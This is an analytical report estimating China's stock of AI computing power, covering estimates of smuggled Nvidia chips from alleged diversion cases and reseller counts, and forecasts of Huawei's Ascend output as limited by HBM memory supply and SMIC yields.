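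IDC's reported fall of 44% to 678,000 implies about 1.2 million chips in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI's revenue and price figures imply H20 sales of only about half a million in that period. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling in the whole of 2025, and treating every smuggled chip as an H100 to maximise the number of units, brings the total to only about 1 million. IDC was therefore probably also counting other products, such as lower-grade data-centre cards that Epoch AI leaves out of its estimates.

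Nobody can convert IDC's figure of 678,000 chips into H100e with any confidence without knowing the mix of models. The chips would add about 100,000 H100e if they were all as fast as an H20, and about 1.7 million if they were all B200s. Some may also be smuggled chips, which belong in another part of the total. The figure is good evidence that Nvidia hardware was still reaching China in large numbers, but it cannot simply be added to the legal stock.

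## Smuggled and diverted chips

Companies do not report smuggled chips to their shareholders, so analysts cannot estimate the number from revenue, as they do for legal purchases. Instead, they start from known smuggling and estimate how much went undetected. The most detailed model, published by Epoch AI in April 2026, estimates a total of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

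Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The diversion estimate counts chips that left legitimate supply chains outside China, and the resale estimate counts chips on sale inside China. Both cover only finished Nvidia chips that physically entered the country. Smuggled memory and foreign-made dies used in Huawei's chips should be counted as part of Chinese production.

### The alleged cases

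For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI collected twelve cases from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two of them account for almost 90% of the compute.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | US criminal charges; the accused co-founder pleaded not guilty |
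| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | The company denies smuggling |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | The chief executive pleaded not guilty |
| Nine smaller cases | about 19,000 | about 18,000 | Mostly unproven; a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s |

Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people, including a Supermicro co-founder, with diverting $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026). TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* reports that the co-founder pleaded not guilty.

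It is less clear how many of those servers reached China. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth arrived, all in April and May 2025. They also claim that brokers sent on most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction, because the company that bought them could not have stored or used so many. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) adds some circumstantial support for this claim. The buyer was reportedly a firm in Bangkok, and running the servers would have taken more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. At the ratio in Epoch AI's table, $510 million corresponds to about 29,000 H100e and the full $2.5 billion to 141,000.

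The Megaspeed case is weaker. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out Nvidia chips from data centres in Southeast Asia, imported at least 136,000 of them between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked in late 2025, it found about 86,000, and Epoch AI's 50,000 is the difference. But Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had seen no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025). It later said that after visiting more warehouses it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. However, Grunewald cites a Bloomberg report that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in late November 2026, as Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI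 Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports, but the listing does not establish that any particular chip went to China. Any missing chips that were serving Chinese customers from Malaysia should be counted as rented compute.

A smaller case in Taiwan gives a rare figure for the share of diverted servers that reaches China. Prosecutors accuse nine people of arranging unauthorised exports of 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips, and say 74 of the servers, or 57%, arrived there. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that the authorities came across the operation while investigating drug smuggling. The case is still before the courts.

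### From known cases to all cases

Epoch AI scales the known cases up by a detection rate, the share of all diverted compute that investigators and journalists have found:

total diverted = compute in known cases that reached China ÷ detection rate

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a 90% range of 10% to 80%, although a footnote in its report gives the upper end as 60%. It based the median on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI expects a higher detection rate for chips than for some other illicit trades, because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler also learn about earlier shipments.

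Dividing 282,000 by 25% gives about 1.1 million H100e, twice the 530,000 that Epoch AI reports as the median of its diversion estimate. The difference arises because Epoch AI discounts the allegations before scaling them up. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China, and between zero and 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. It then multiplies everything by about 80% to allow for inaccurate reporting. At the midpoints of those ranges, the calculation is:

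(106,000 Supermicro + 55,000 Megaspeed + 30,000 other cases) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e

| Detection rate | From all 282,000 H100e | From the discounted 153,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,130,000 | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The right-hand column is close to Epoch AI's diversion estimate, which has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The remaining gap at the median probably comes from the shape of the distributions Epoch AI used for the two large cases. In the table, varying the detection rate alone produces almost the full width of the range.

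If Nvidia is right that Megaspeed's chips are where they should be, the discounted total drops to about 109,000 H100e, and the estimate that assumes 25% detection drops from 610,000 to about 435,000.

More recently, two people told The Information that a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments, which moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. Tom's Hardware describes most of them as H100s and H200s, so they would equal roughly 240,000 H100e. Grunewald notes that the overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases is unclear. Depending on that overlap, the allegation would raise Epoch AI's figure of 282,000 to between 410,000 and 520,000.

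It is unclear how such a discovery should change the estimated total. If the detection rate stays at 25% and the 80% accuracy discount applies, every 100,000 H100e of new allegations adds 320,000 H100e to the total. But new allegations are also evidence that investigators are finding more of the trade than the model assumed. In that case the detection rate should rise, and the total might hardly change. ChinaTalk faced the same problem with its own model. After news of the Supermicro charges, it raised its minimum for smuggling in 2025, and its median for that year rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

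The formula also treats every smuggled chip as equally likely to be detected. A $2.5 billion scheme is probably easier to detect than a broker moving a few dozen chips a month. If investigators have already found most of the big schemes, a 25% detection rate is too low for most of the trade, and the estimated total is too high.

### Counting sellers inside China

Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors selling restricted chips in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year, so it doesn't depend on a detection rate. The vendors can be counted because Chinese law allows them to advertise openly.

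The vendor count comes from reporters' searches for sellers. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal identified more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them, while the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting. It uses 204 to 12,000 chips a year for sales per vendor. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

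Both 2024 ranges are lopsided, so this estimate uses their geometric midpoints, about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips sold per vendor, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors and the rest go directly to the companies that use them, which raises the total to about 146,000. But a few very large sellers pull the average well above the midpoint. If sales per vendor follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values, the average is about 2,700 chips and the 2024 total is almost 250,000.

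Large sellers mattered more in 2025. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China illicitly between April and July, while the United States was blocking sales of the H20. Almost $400 million of that reportedly went through a single reseller. Epoch AI therefore allowed for much larger sellers during those months.

The result also depends on how closely the vendors' sales vary together. Epoch AI combined a shock shared by the whole market with separate variation for each vendor. If the errors of the 75 vendors were fully independent, they would mostly cancel and the total would look much too certain, but if one random number set the average for all of them, the range would be unrealistically wide.

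Its resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025 and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The resale evidence is less reliable than the indictments, since brokers have reasons to exaggerate their stock and several may advertise the same servers, but it does not depend on prosecutors having detected the smuggling.

### Combining the two estimates

The two ranges overlap heavily, which is mildly reassuring. Epoch AI combines them with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value from the diversion estimate and another from the resale estimate thousands of times, each time averaging the two with more weight on diversion. This produces the headline median of 660,000 H100e and the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

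Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging in this way narrows the range. A very high draw from one estimate is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other, so few of the averages are extreme. But both estimates are of the same number, so if one draw puts smuggling at 300,000 and the other at 2 million, at least one of them is badly wrong, and there is no particular reason to believe a figure in between.

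The calculations below combine the two estimates in other ways to show how much the method matters. They treat both as lognormal and give the diversion estimate 60% of the weight, except in the last row, where the weights depend on the width of each range. The 60% weight is an assumption, but it closely reproduces Epoch AI's published result.

| Method of combining | Median H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
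| Average independent draws, as Epoch AI does | 660,000 | 290,000–1.5 million |
| Average draws that are high or low together | 600,000 | 200,000–1.9 million |
| Use one estimate or the other, chosen at random each time | 590,000 | 190,000–1.9 million |
| Treat them as two independent measurements of one number | 600,000 | 270,000–1.3 million |

Every alternative gives a median of about 600,000, which is lower than Epoch AI's. Averaging independent draws raises the median because both distributions have long upper tails, as Epoch AI also points out. The range depends on whether the two estimates could be wrong for the same reason. Their biggest uncertainties differ, since the detection rate isn't used in the vendor count. But five of the smaller cases appear in both sets of evidence, and the chips in the Financial Times report may partly overlap with those in the Supermicro indictment, because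 the newspaper's sources described Supermicro servers as popular on the black market. A range of about 200,000 to 1.9 million is safer for anyone who needs to know how large the stock might be.

### Two lower estimates

Later estimates build on one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a possible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated two kinds of smuggling operation, one where shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and one where cloud companies acting as fronts buy in bulk and pass on a portion.

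As a check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considers that data patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS's median estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the training compute and 6% of the inference compute China acquired in 2024.

ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e by adding CNAS's median of 140,000 chips for 2024 to the median of 312,000 H100e from its own simulation for 2025. It counted each chip in the CNAS figure as one H100e, but CNAS had assumed that about a third of them were slower A100s. Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to about 103,000 H100e, which would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

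| | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| H100e in 2024 | 103,000 (ChinaTalk uses 140,000) | 159,000 |
| Chips in 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e in 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

Most of the gap between ChinaTalk's total and Epoch AI's comes from 2025. Epoch AI estimates 64,000 more chips for that year, which explains a little over half of the 168,000 H100e difference. The rest comes from the mix of chip models. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100e, while ChinaTalk's figures imply about 30%. The evidence favours a high Blackwell share. The Financial Times found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most sought-after model and widely available, and the Supermicro indictment describes B200s going to China from April 2025.

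ChinaTalk's 90% range, from 193,500 to 1,345,000, is also wider than its inputs justify. Its lower end equals the CNAS lower end for 2024 (17,500) plus ChinaTalk's for 2025 (176,000), and its upper end equals the sum of the two upper ends (780,000 and 565,000). The total would reach either end only if both years were at the same extreme. A simulation that drew the two years independently would give a narrower range, though the extremes would be more likely if the same mistake affected both years.

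ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 and Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 roughly agree, but they share much of their evidence, so they are not independent. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor count and its normal range of sales per vendor from CNAS, and both Epoch AI and ChinaTalk adjusted for the same indictment. If CNAS misread the 2024 press reports, the error would affect both estimates.

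### Trade records and purchase contracts

Customs data can be used to check the smuggling estimates without relying on press reports or prosecutors. Epoch AI estimates that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, according to Fernholz in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*. Its central estimate for chips smuggled into China over the same period is 466,000. Even if all of Malaysia's imports had gone on to China, at least 190,000 chips would have had to arrive by other routes. Most of the imports probably stayed in Malaysia, which has many working data centres serving Chinese and other customers. So if Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is about right, Malaysia cannot be the main route. This is consistent with the Supermicro case, in which the alleged buyer of the servers was in Thailand.

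Taiwanese export figures show Malaysia's GPU imports rising from $1.12 billion in January 2025 to $2.74 billion in April, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. At about $31,000 per chip, the average implied by Epoch AI's Supermicro figures, the April imports would be roughly 88,000 chips, almost a third of Epoch AI's two-year total. The number of AI chips is probably lower, because the customs category may include other graphics hardware. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, McGuire argues that Southeast Asian countries took over demand that used to come from China. He ranks Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia among the world's eight largest AI-chip importers relative to the size of their economies. Import data don't show how many chips stayed in those countries and how many moved on.

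Fernholz also writes that Epoch AI estimates about two million advanced chips entered China covertly in 2024 and 2025. That is more than four times the central estimate in Epoch AI's April report and well above the upper end of its range, about 1.1 million. Either Epoch AI has since revised its estimate sharply, or Fernholz confused it with another figure.

C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. One Hong Kong importer traded $8.7 million in one day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS also found 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, in the purchase contracts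 of Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain about 450 chips, roughly 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate.

C4ADS says in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) that its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the records. The university contracts are weaker evidence of smuggling than the shipments. The report's examples include four A100s bought by a state research institute and a tender for two A800s. Nvidia sold both models to China legally before export controls covered them, so a contract signed in 2025 could be for second-hand chips that were legal when they arrived. The records confirm that small orders still reach buyers through regional resellers, but they do almost nothing to narrow estimates of the total.

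Loan documents may eventually be more useful, because lenders want to know exactly what they are lending against. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg story about a Shanghai data centre with reported links to a Megaspeed executive, describes a company that pledged a GB300 rack with 72 Blackwell chips as security for a 96 million yuan loan. The filing gave the rack's serial number, which reporters traced to a manufacturer in Taiwan. It is unclear how the rack reached Shanghai, and Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted it. One rack is only about 180 H100e, but a systematic search of such filings could identify chips inside China one by one. Grunewald cites other filings that describe the AI developer Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers within China, though Moonshot disputes those filings.

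### The claim of 1.5 gigawatts

In November 2026 SemiAnalysis published a much larger figure, measured in electrical power. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, not counting the models Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The figure comes from the firm's commercial model of where AI chips go after production. Tom's Hardware points out that SemiAnalysis did not disclose the number of chips or how many belong to each generation.

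To convert gigawatts to chips, an analyst has to know what the power covers. Tom's Hardware thinks SemiAnalysis probably multiplied the number of chips by each chip's rated power. An H200 is rated at up to 700 watts and a B200 at up to 1,000, so 1.5 gigawatts would be 2.14 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s. (The article's headline says "up to 1.5 million", which is the lower of those two figures.)

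The figure could instead mean critical IT power, which covers whole servers and the network between them. In an older article on data centres, SemiAnalysis equates 10 gigawatts of critical IT power with 7.3 million H100s, or about 1,370 watts per chip. The table shows both readings, assuming that a B200 server needs proportionally as much extra power as an H100 server. The last column uses Epoch AI's approximate mix for 2024 and 2025, about 30% B200s with the rest counted as H100s.

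| What the 1.5 GW covers | All H200s | All B200s | Epoch AI's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 2.1 million chips, 2.1 million H100e | 1.5 million chips, 3.8 million H100e | 1.9 million chips, 2.8 million H100e |
| Whole servers and network | 1.1 million chips, 1.1 million H100e | 0.8 million chips, 1.9 million H100e | 1.0 million chips, 1.4 million H100e |

Only two of the six results fall within Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. Both come from assuming that SemiAnalysis meant whole servers and that at most a minority of the chips were Blackwells. Both are still well above Epoch AI's median.

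Some of that difference arises because Epoch AI stopped counting at the end of 2025 and SemiAnalysis published more than ten months later. If smuggling had continued at Epoch AI's central rate for 2025, another 400,000 H100e would have arrived by the end of October 2026, bringing the total to almost 1.1 million, which would match the lowest result in the table. That total may be too high if the prosecutions have slowed the trade. Licensed H200s could also account for a small part of the 1.5 gigawatts. Nvidia's sales support a maximum of 89,000 of them, which would use about 62 megawatts at their rated power.

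The chips-alone reading is much harder to accept. With Epoch AI's mix, it implies about 2.8 million H100e, or 2.4 million after subtracting 400,000 for 2026. Epoch AI's discounted cases, about 153,000 H100e, would then be just over 6% of the trade, below the 10% that Epoch AI treats as a low detection rate. Moving 1.9 million chips would also take more than twenty schemes the size of the alleged Supermicro one. Over a dozen people involved in or familiar with US investigations told Bloomberg in 2025 that they knew of no network able to bring even 100,000 high-end chips to one site, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*. The Supermicro charges have since made large networks more credible, though they do not describe a single site on that scale.

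China would have had enough electricity and buildings for either amount. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the country's data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, so the high figure of 1.5 gigawatts would take up about 6% of it. SemiAnalysis could settle much of the disagreement by publishing its chip counts by model and year.

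## Chips made in China

Chinese-made chips are the largest part of the AI compute stock inside China. ChinaTalk puts them at about 904,000 H100e through the end of 2025. "Chinese-made" is slightly misleading, because much of that compute comes from Huawei chips built with Korean memory and, in many cases, Taiwanese silicon. Forecasts of future output depend mainly on how quickly Chinese companies can replace the Korean memory.

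### From silicon to finished chip

An AI chip is an assembly of several parts. A foundry prints circuits onto a silicon wafer and cuts it into logic dies. A memory company stacks ordinary memory dies into HBM. A packaging company then mounts the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin base that carries thousands of connections between them. The scarcest part determines how many chips come out:

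finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Huawei's Ascend 910C needs two logic dies and eight 16-gigabyte HBM stacks. With 2 million good dies and 4 million stacks, Huawei could assemble 500,000 910Cs and would have a million dies left over. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield (the share of assembled chips that work) of 80%, which would leave 400,000 working chips. Packaging capacity could also limit production, but China has a large packaging industry, and most analysts treat logic dies or HBM as the limit.

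### The stock at the end of 2025

| Designer | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 115,000 | 21,700 |
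| Total | 2,445,000 | 904,000 |

Huawei accounts for about half of the chips in ChinaTalk's count but 78% of the computing power. The other designers' chips average 0.17 H100e each, a little more than an H20. Some of the smaller companies' figures stop in mid-2025, and ChinaTalk leaves out a few firms that publish no specifications, so its estimate of 204,000 H100e from designers other than Huawei is probably a little low. Doubling the figures for Enflame, Iluvatar and Moore Threads would add only about 28,000 H100e.

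The Huawei figures matter much more, and published estimates have differed widely. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, close to ChinaTalk's total. But the US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, and people familiar with Huawei's plans put its output at 300,000 to 400,000. Epoch AI wrote in July 2025 that Huawei had reportedly made 200,000 910Bs in 2024, and has since estimated 800,000 Ascends for 2025.

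If Huawei made only 200,000 910Bs in 2024 and 200,000 910Cs in 2025, its chips would come to about 221,000 H100e instead of 701,000. The whole domestic stock would then be about 425,000 H100e, well below the low end of ChinaTalk's range, 560,000. McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the US government, takes the official figure seriously. He also cites SemiAnalysis for an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. He may have the wrong year. In their September 2025 report, Patel and colleagues forecast 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026 and called the 200,000 figure for 2025 far too low.

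The higher estimates are more convincing because they fit the amount of foreign memory Chinese firms are known to have bought. But they are not independent of each other, because Epoch AI's model of Huawei takes several of its main inputs from SemiAnalysis, and ChinaTalk took its Huawei numbers from Epoch AI.

### Taiwanese dies and Korean memory

The 910B uses one logic die and the 910C uses two, so the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count contain 1.9 million dies. If 20% of dies are lost in packaging, Huawei needed about 2.4 million. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei, in violation of export controls, obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips. TSMC's dies could therefore have supplied every Huawei chip in the count.

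A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from either Samsung or SK Hynix, both Korean, but a teardown covers only a few chips and doesn't show that TSMC made all the dies. SMIC, China's leading foundry, was also making Ascend dies, and SemiAnalysis expected it to make more of them in 2025 than Huawei had memory for. According to Epoch AI, TSMC made its dies on orders from the Chinese firm Sophgo, then stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities. TSMC maintains that it followed the rules.

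The memory is easier to trace. The US announced controls on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold China 11.4 million stacks in total, 7 million of them in that December. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million. At eight stacks per chip and 80% packaging yield, Samsung's December shipments alone were enough for 700,000 910Cs, more than ChinaTalk's total count of that chip.

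Epoch AI works out how much of this stockpile Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Huawei's assumed 80% share of 13 million stacks of 16 GB | 166 million GB |
| Memory in the 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 | 97 million GB |
| Memory Huawei used, allowing for 80% packaging yield | 122 million GB |
| Memory left for 2026 | 45 million GB |
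| 910Cs that memory could supply, at 128 GB each and 80% yield | 280,000 |

The remainder is sensitive to both 80% assumptions. It would be 150,000 chips if either the share of stacks Huawei got or the share of its packages that worked were 70%, and 410,000 if either were 90%. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips because it thinks smuggled HBM supplied part of Huawei's 2025 production, leaving more of the stockpile for 2026. Either way, it expects the stockpile to run out during 2026.

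### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI based its estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 on how many chips the memory from each source could supply. In the table, each 910C counts as about 0.8 H100e and each Ascend 950 as 0.505. The Ascend 950 performs 1 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory that is not HBM | 750,000 | 379,000 |
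| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 344,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 884,000 |

The total matches Epoch AI's published figure of 880,000 H100e, apart from rounding. Only 14% of it comes from chips with Chinese HBM. Another 43% depends on foreign HBM, most of which Huawei cannot replace once the stockpile runs out.

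The remaining 43% comes from the 950PR, which probably uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones and laptops. Epoch AI infers this from the chip's low bandwidth and from a purported photograph in which the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, which needs less bandwidth. In 2025, SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and predicted that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM.

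Epoch AI's estimate also agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because half of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate are 950PRs, and the 950PR count comes from a press report of Huawei's own plans.

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now look doubtful for 2026. The main HBM supplier is supposed to be CXMT, China's largest memory company, and XMC is expected to contribute a smaller amount. CNews' *Дерзкий новичок из Китая взялся за выпуск передовой памяти для ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), citing an October Reuters report, says CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, against about 70% at SK Hynix. Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) found in late November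 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the manufacturer. If none of these chips is finished in 2026, Huawei's output drops to about 1.26 million chips, or 760,000 H100e.

Prices also point to a shortage. CNews reports that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar raised their chip prices by 20% to 50% in September.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's AI compute production. On that basis, the other designers would add about 220,000 H100e in 2026, and the stock of Chinese-made chips would reach about 2 million H100e by the end of the year, before any losses. Cambricon alone is aiming for 500,000 chips, or about 130,000 H100e at ChinaTalk's conversion rate. Tom's Hardware points out that Cambricon must compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and also needs large amounts of HBM.

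### What Chinese HBM alone could support

For the years after the stockpile runs out, Epoch AI models how many chips Huawei could make using only HBM from CXMT and XMC. The main input is the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM each month. Epoch AI takes this from another SemiAnalysis report, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), which gives year-end estimates of 5,000 for 2025, 30,000 for 2026, 55,000 for 2027 and 100,000 for 2028.

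Epoch AI treats those numbers as the rate CXMT reaches at the end of each year, and it allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip. Chips completed in 2026 therefore use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, when CXMT was making far fewer than the 30,000 a month assumed for December 2026. If CXMT expanded steadily, it would start about 100,000 wafers in that period, compared with 360,000 in a full year at the December rate. Epoch AI says these two adjustments cut its 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

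It then assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it. It also assumes XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. On these assumptions, Huawei would make about 120,000 H100e with Chinese HBM in 2026 and just under 1 million in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's expected output that year. Huawei would need until 2028 to make as much compute with Chinese HBM as it makes from all sources in 2026.

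The HBM shortage matters less over time. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte as Huawei's, so it gets about 200 times as much computing power from its supply. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in HBM to shrink to 11 times by 2028 and its lead in computing per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, for a total of about 100 times. By then, SMIC's manufacturing process would hold Huawei back about as much as the supply of memory does.

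Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 assumes that Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei makes only its planned Ascend 980, and that this chip has 384 GB of HBM and eight times the speed of the 950, though Huawei has not published its specifications. Huawei would then produce about 3 million to 4.5 million chips in 2030, equivalent to 12 million to 18 million H100s.

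The optimistic case is far from a central forecast. Epoch AI cites analysts who expect CXMT to triple its total capacity by 2030. If the HBM share also rises as expected, CXMT's HBM wafers would increase about tenfold. Scaling the optimistic result down in proportion gives roughly 6 million to 9 million H100e. Other estimates put China's total at 1.4 million memory wafers a month, which would give 8 million to 13 million H100e.

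Even the lowest of those figures is more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China had in early 2026, and Huawei would add it in a single year. Stacking logic dies on top of each other, a technique Huawei calls LogicFolding, could raise output further, but Huawei does not plan to use it in an Ascend chip before 2030.

### Why the forecasts differ

| Forecast for Huawei in 2026 | Chips |
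|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 1,000,000 |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 1,500,000 |
| McGuire, high case | 2,000,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, no shortage of HBM | more than 5,000,000 |

The highest and lowest forecasts differ about twentyfold, and SemiAnalysis published figures near both ends. Its analysts think SMIC can make plenty of logic dies but CXMT cannot make enough HBM to go with them. Taken alone, the SMIC estimate would suggest that Huawei is about to make millions of chips. The bullish and cautious forecasts therefore differ mainly in whether they assume memory still limits production.

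The optimistic view of SMIC's output is plausible but depends on its yields, the share of dies that work. Patel and colleagues estimated its capacity for advanced chips (7 nanometres or below) at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they expected Huawei to open factories of its own. Yield estimates are much less certain. In 2025 Epoch AI cited reports of yields below 50% at SMIC, compared with 90% at TSMC.

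Larger dies fail more often because each one is more likely to contain a defect. In an illustration in its Huawei report, Epoch AI supposes that 70% of phone-chip dies measuring 137 square millimetres work. The same density of defects would spoil most Ascend dies:

| | 910C die | 950 die |
|---|---|---|
| Area | about 665 mm² | about 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | about 80 | about 140 |
| Share that work | 18% | 35% |
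| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |

Making five million 910Cs in a year would require 10 million good dies. At 14 good dies per wafer, that would take 60,000 wafers a month, which is all of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity in 2026. At a 50% yield, it would take only about 21,000 wafers a month.

Huawei's needs are much smaller. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would take about 4,500 wafers a month, even at the low yield in the table. McGuire says in *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an October 2025 ChinaTalk interview, that China also makes more than 50 million smartphone chips a year on the same production lines. Those would take roughly 13,000 wafers a month if they match the phone chip in Epoch AI's illustration. Together, the Ascend and smartphone chips would use less than a third of SMIC's estimated capacity, so logic would become the limit only if SMIC is doing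 considerably worse than estimated.

McGuire thinks that is possible. Huawei's 950 is slower than the 910C it replaces, which he reads as a sign that SMIC may be struggling and that TSMC may have made nearly all of the earlier dies. Epoch AI attributes the lower speed to Huawei choosing smaller dies so that more of them would work. The table supports Epoch AI's reading, since a wafer yields more than three times as many good dies at the smaller size. But Huawei would also choose smaller dies if SMIC could not make the larger one economically, so the two explanations are similar.

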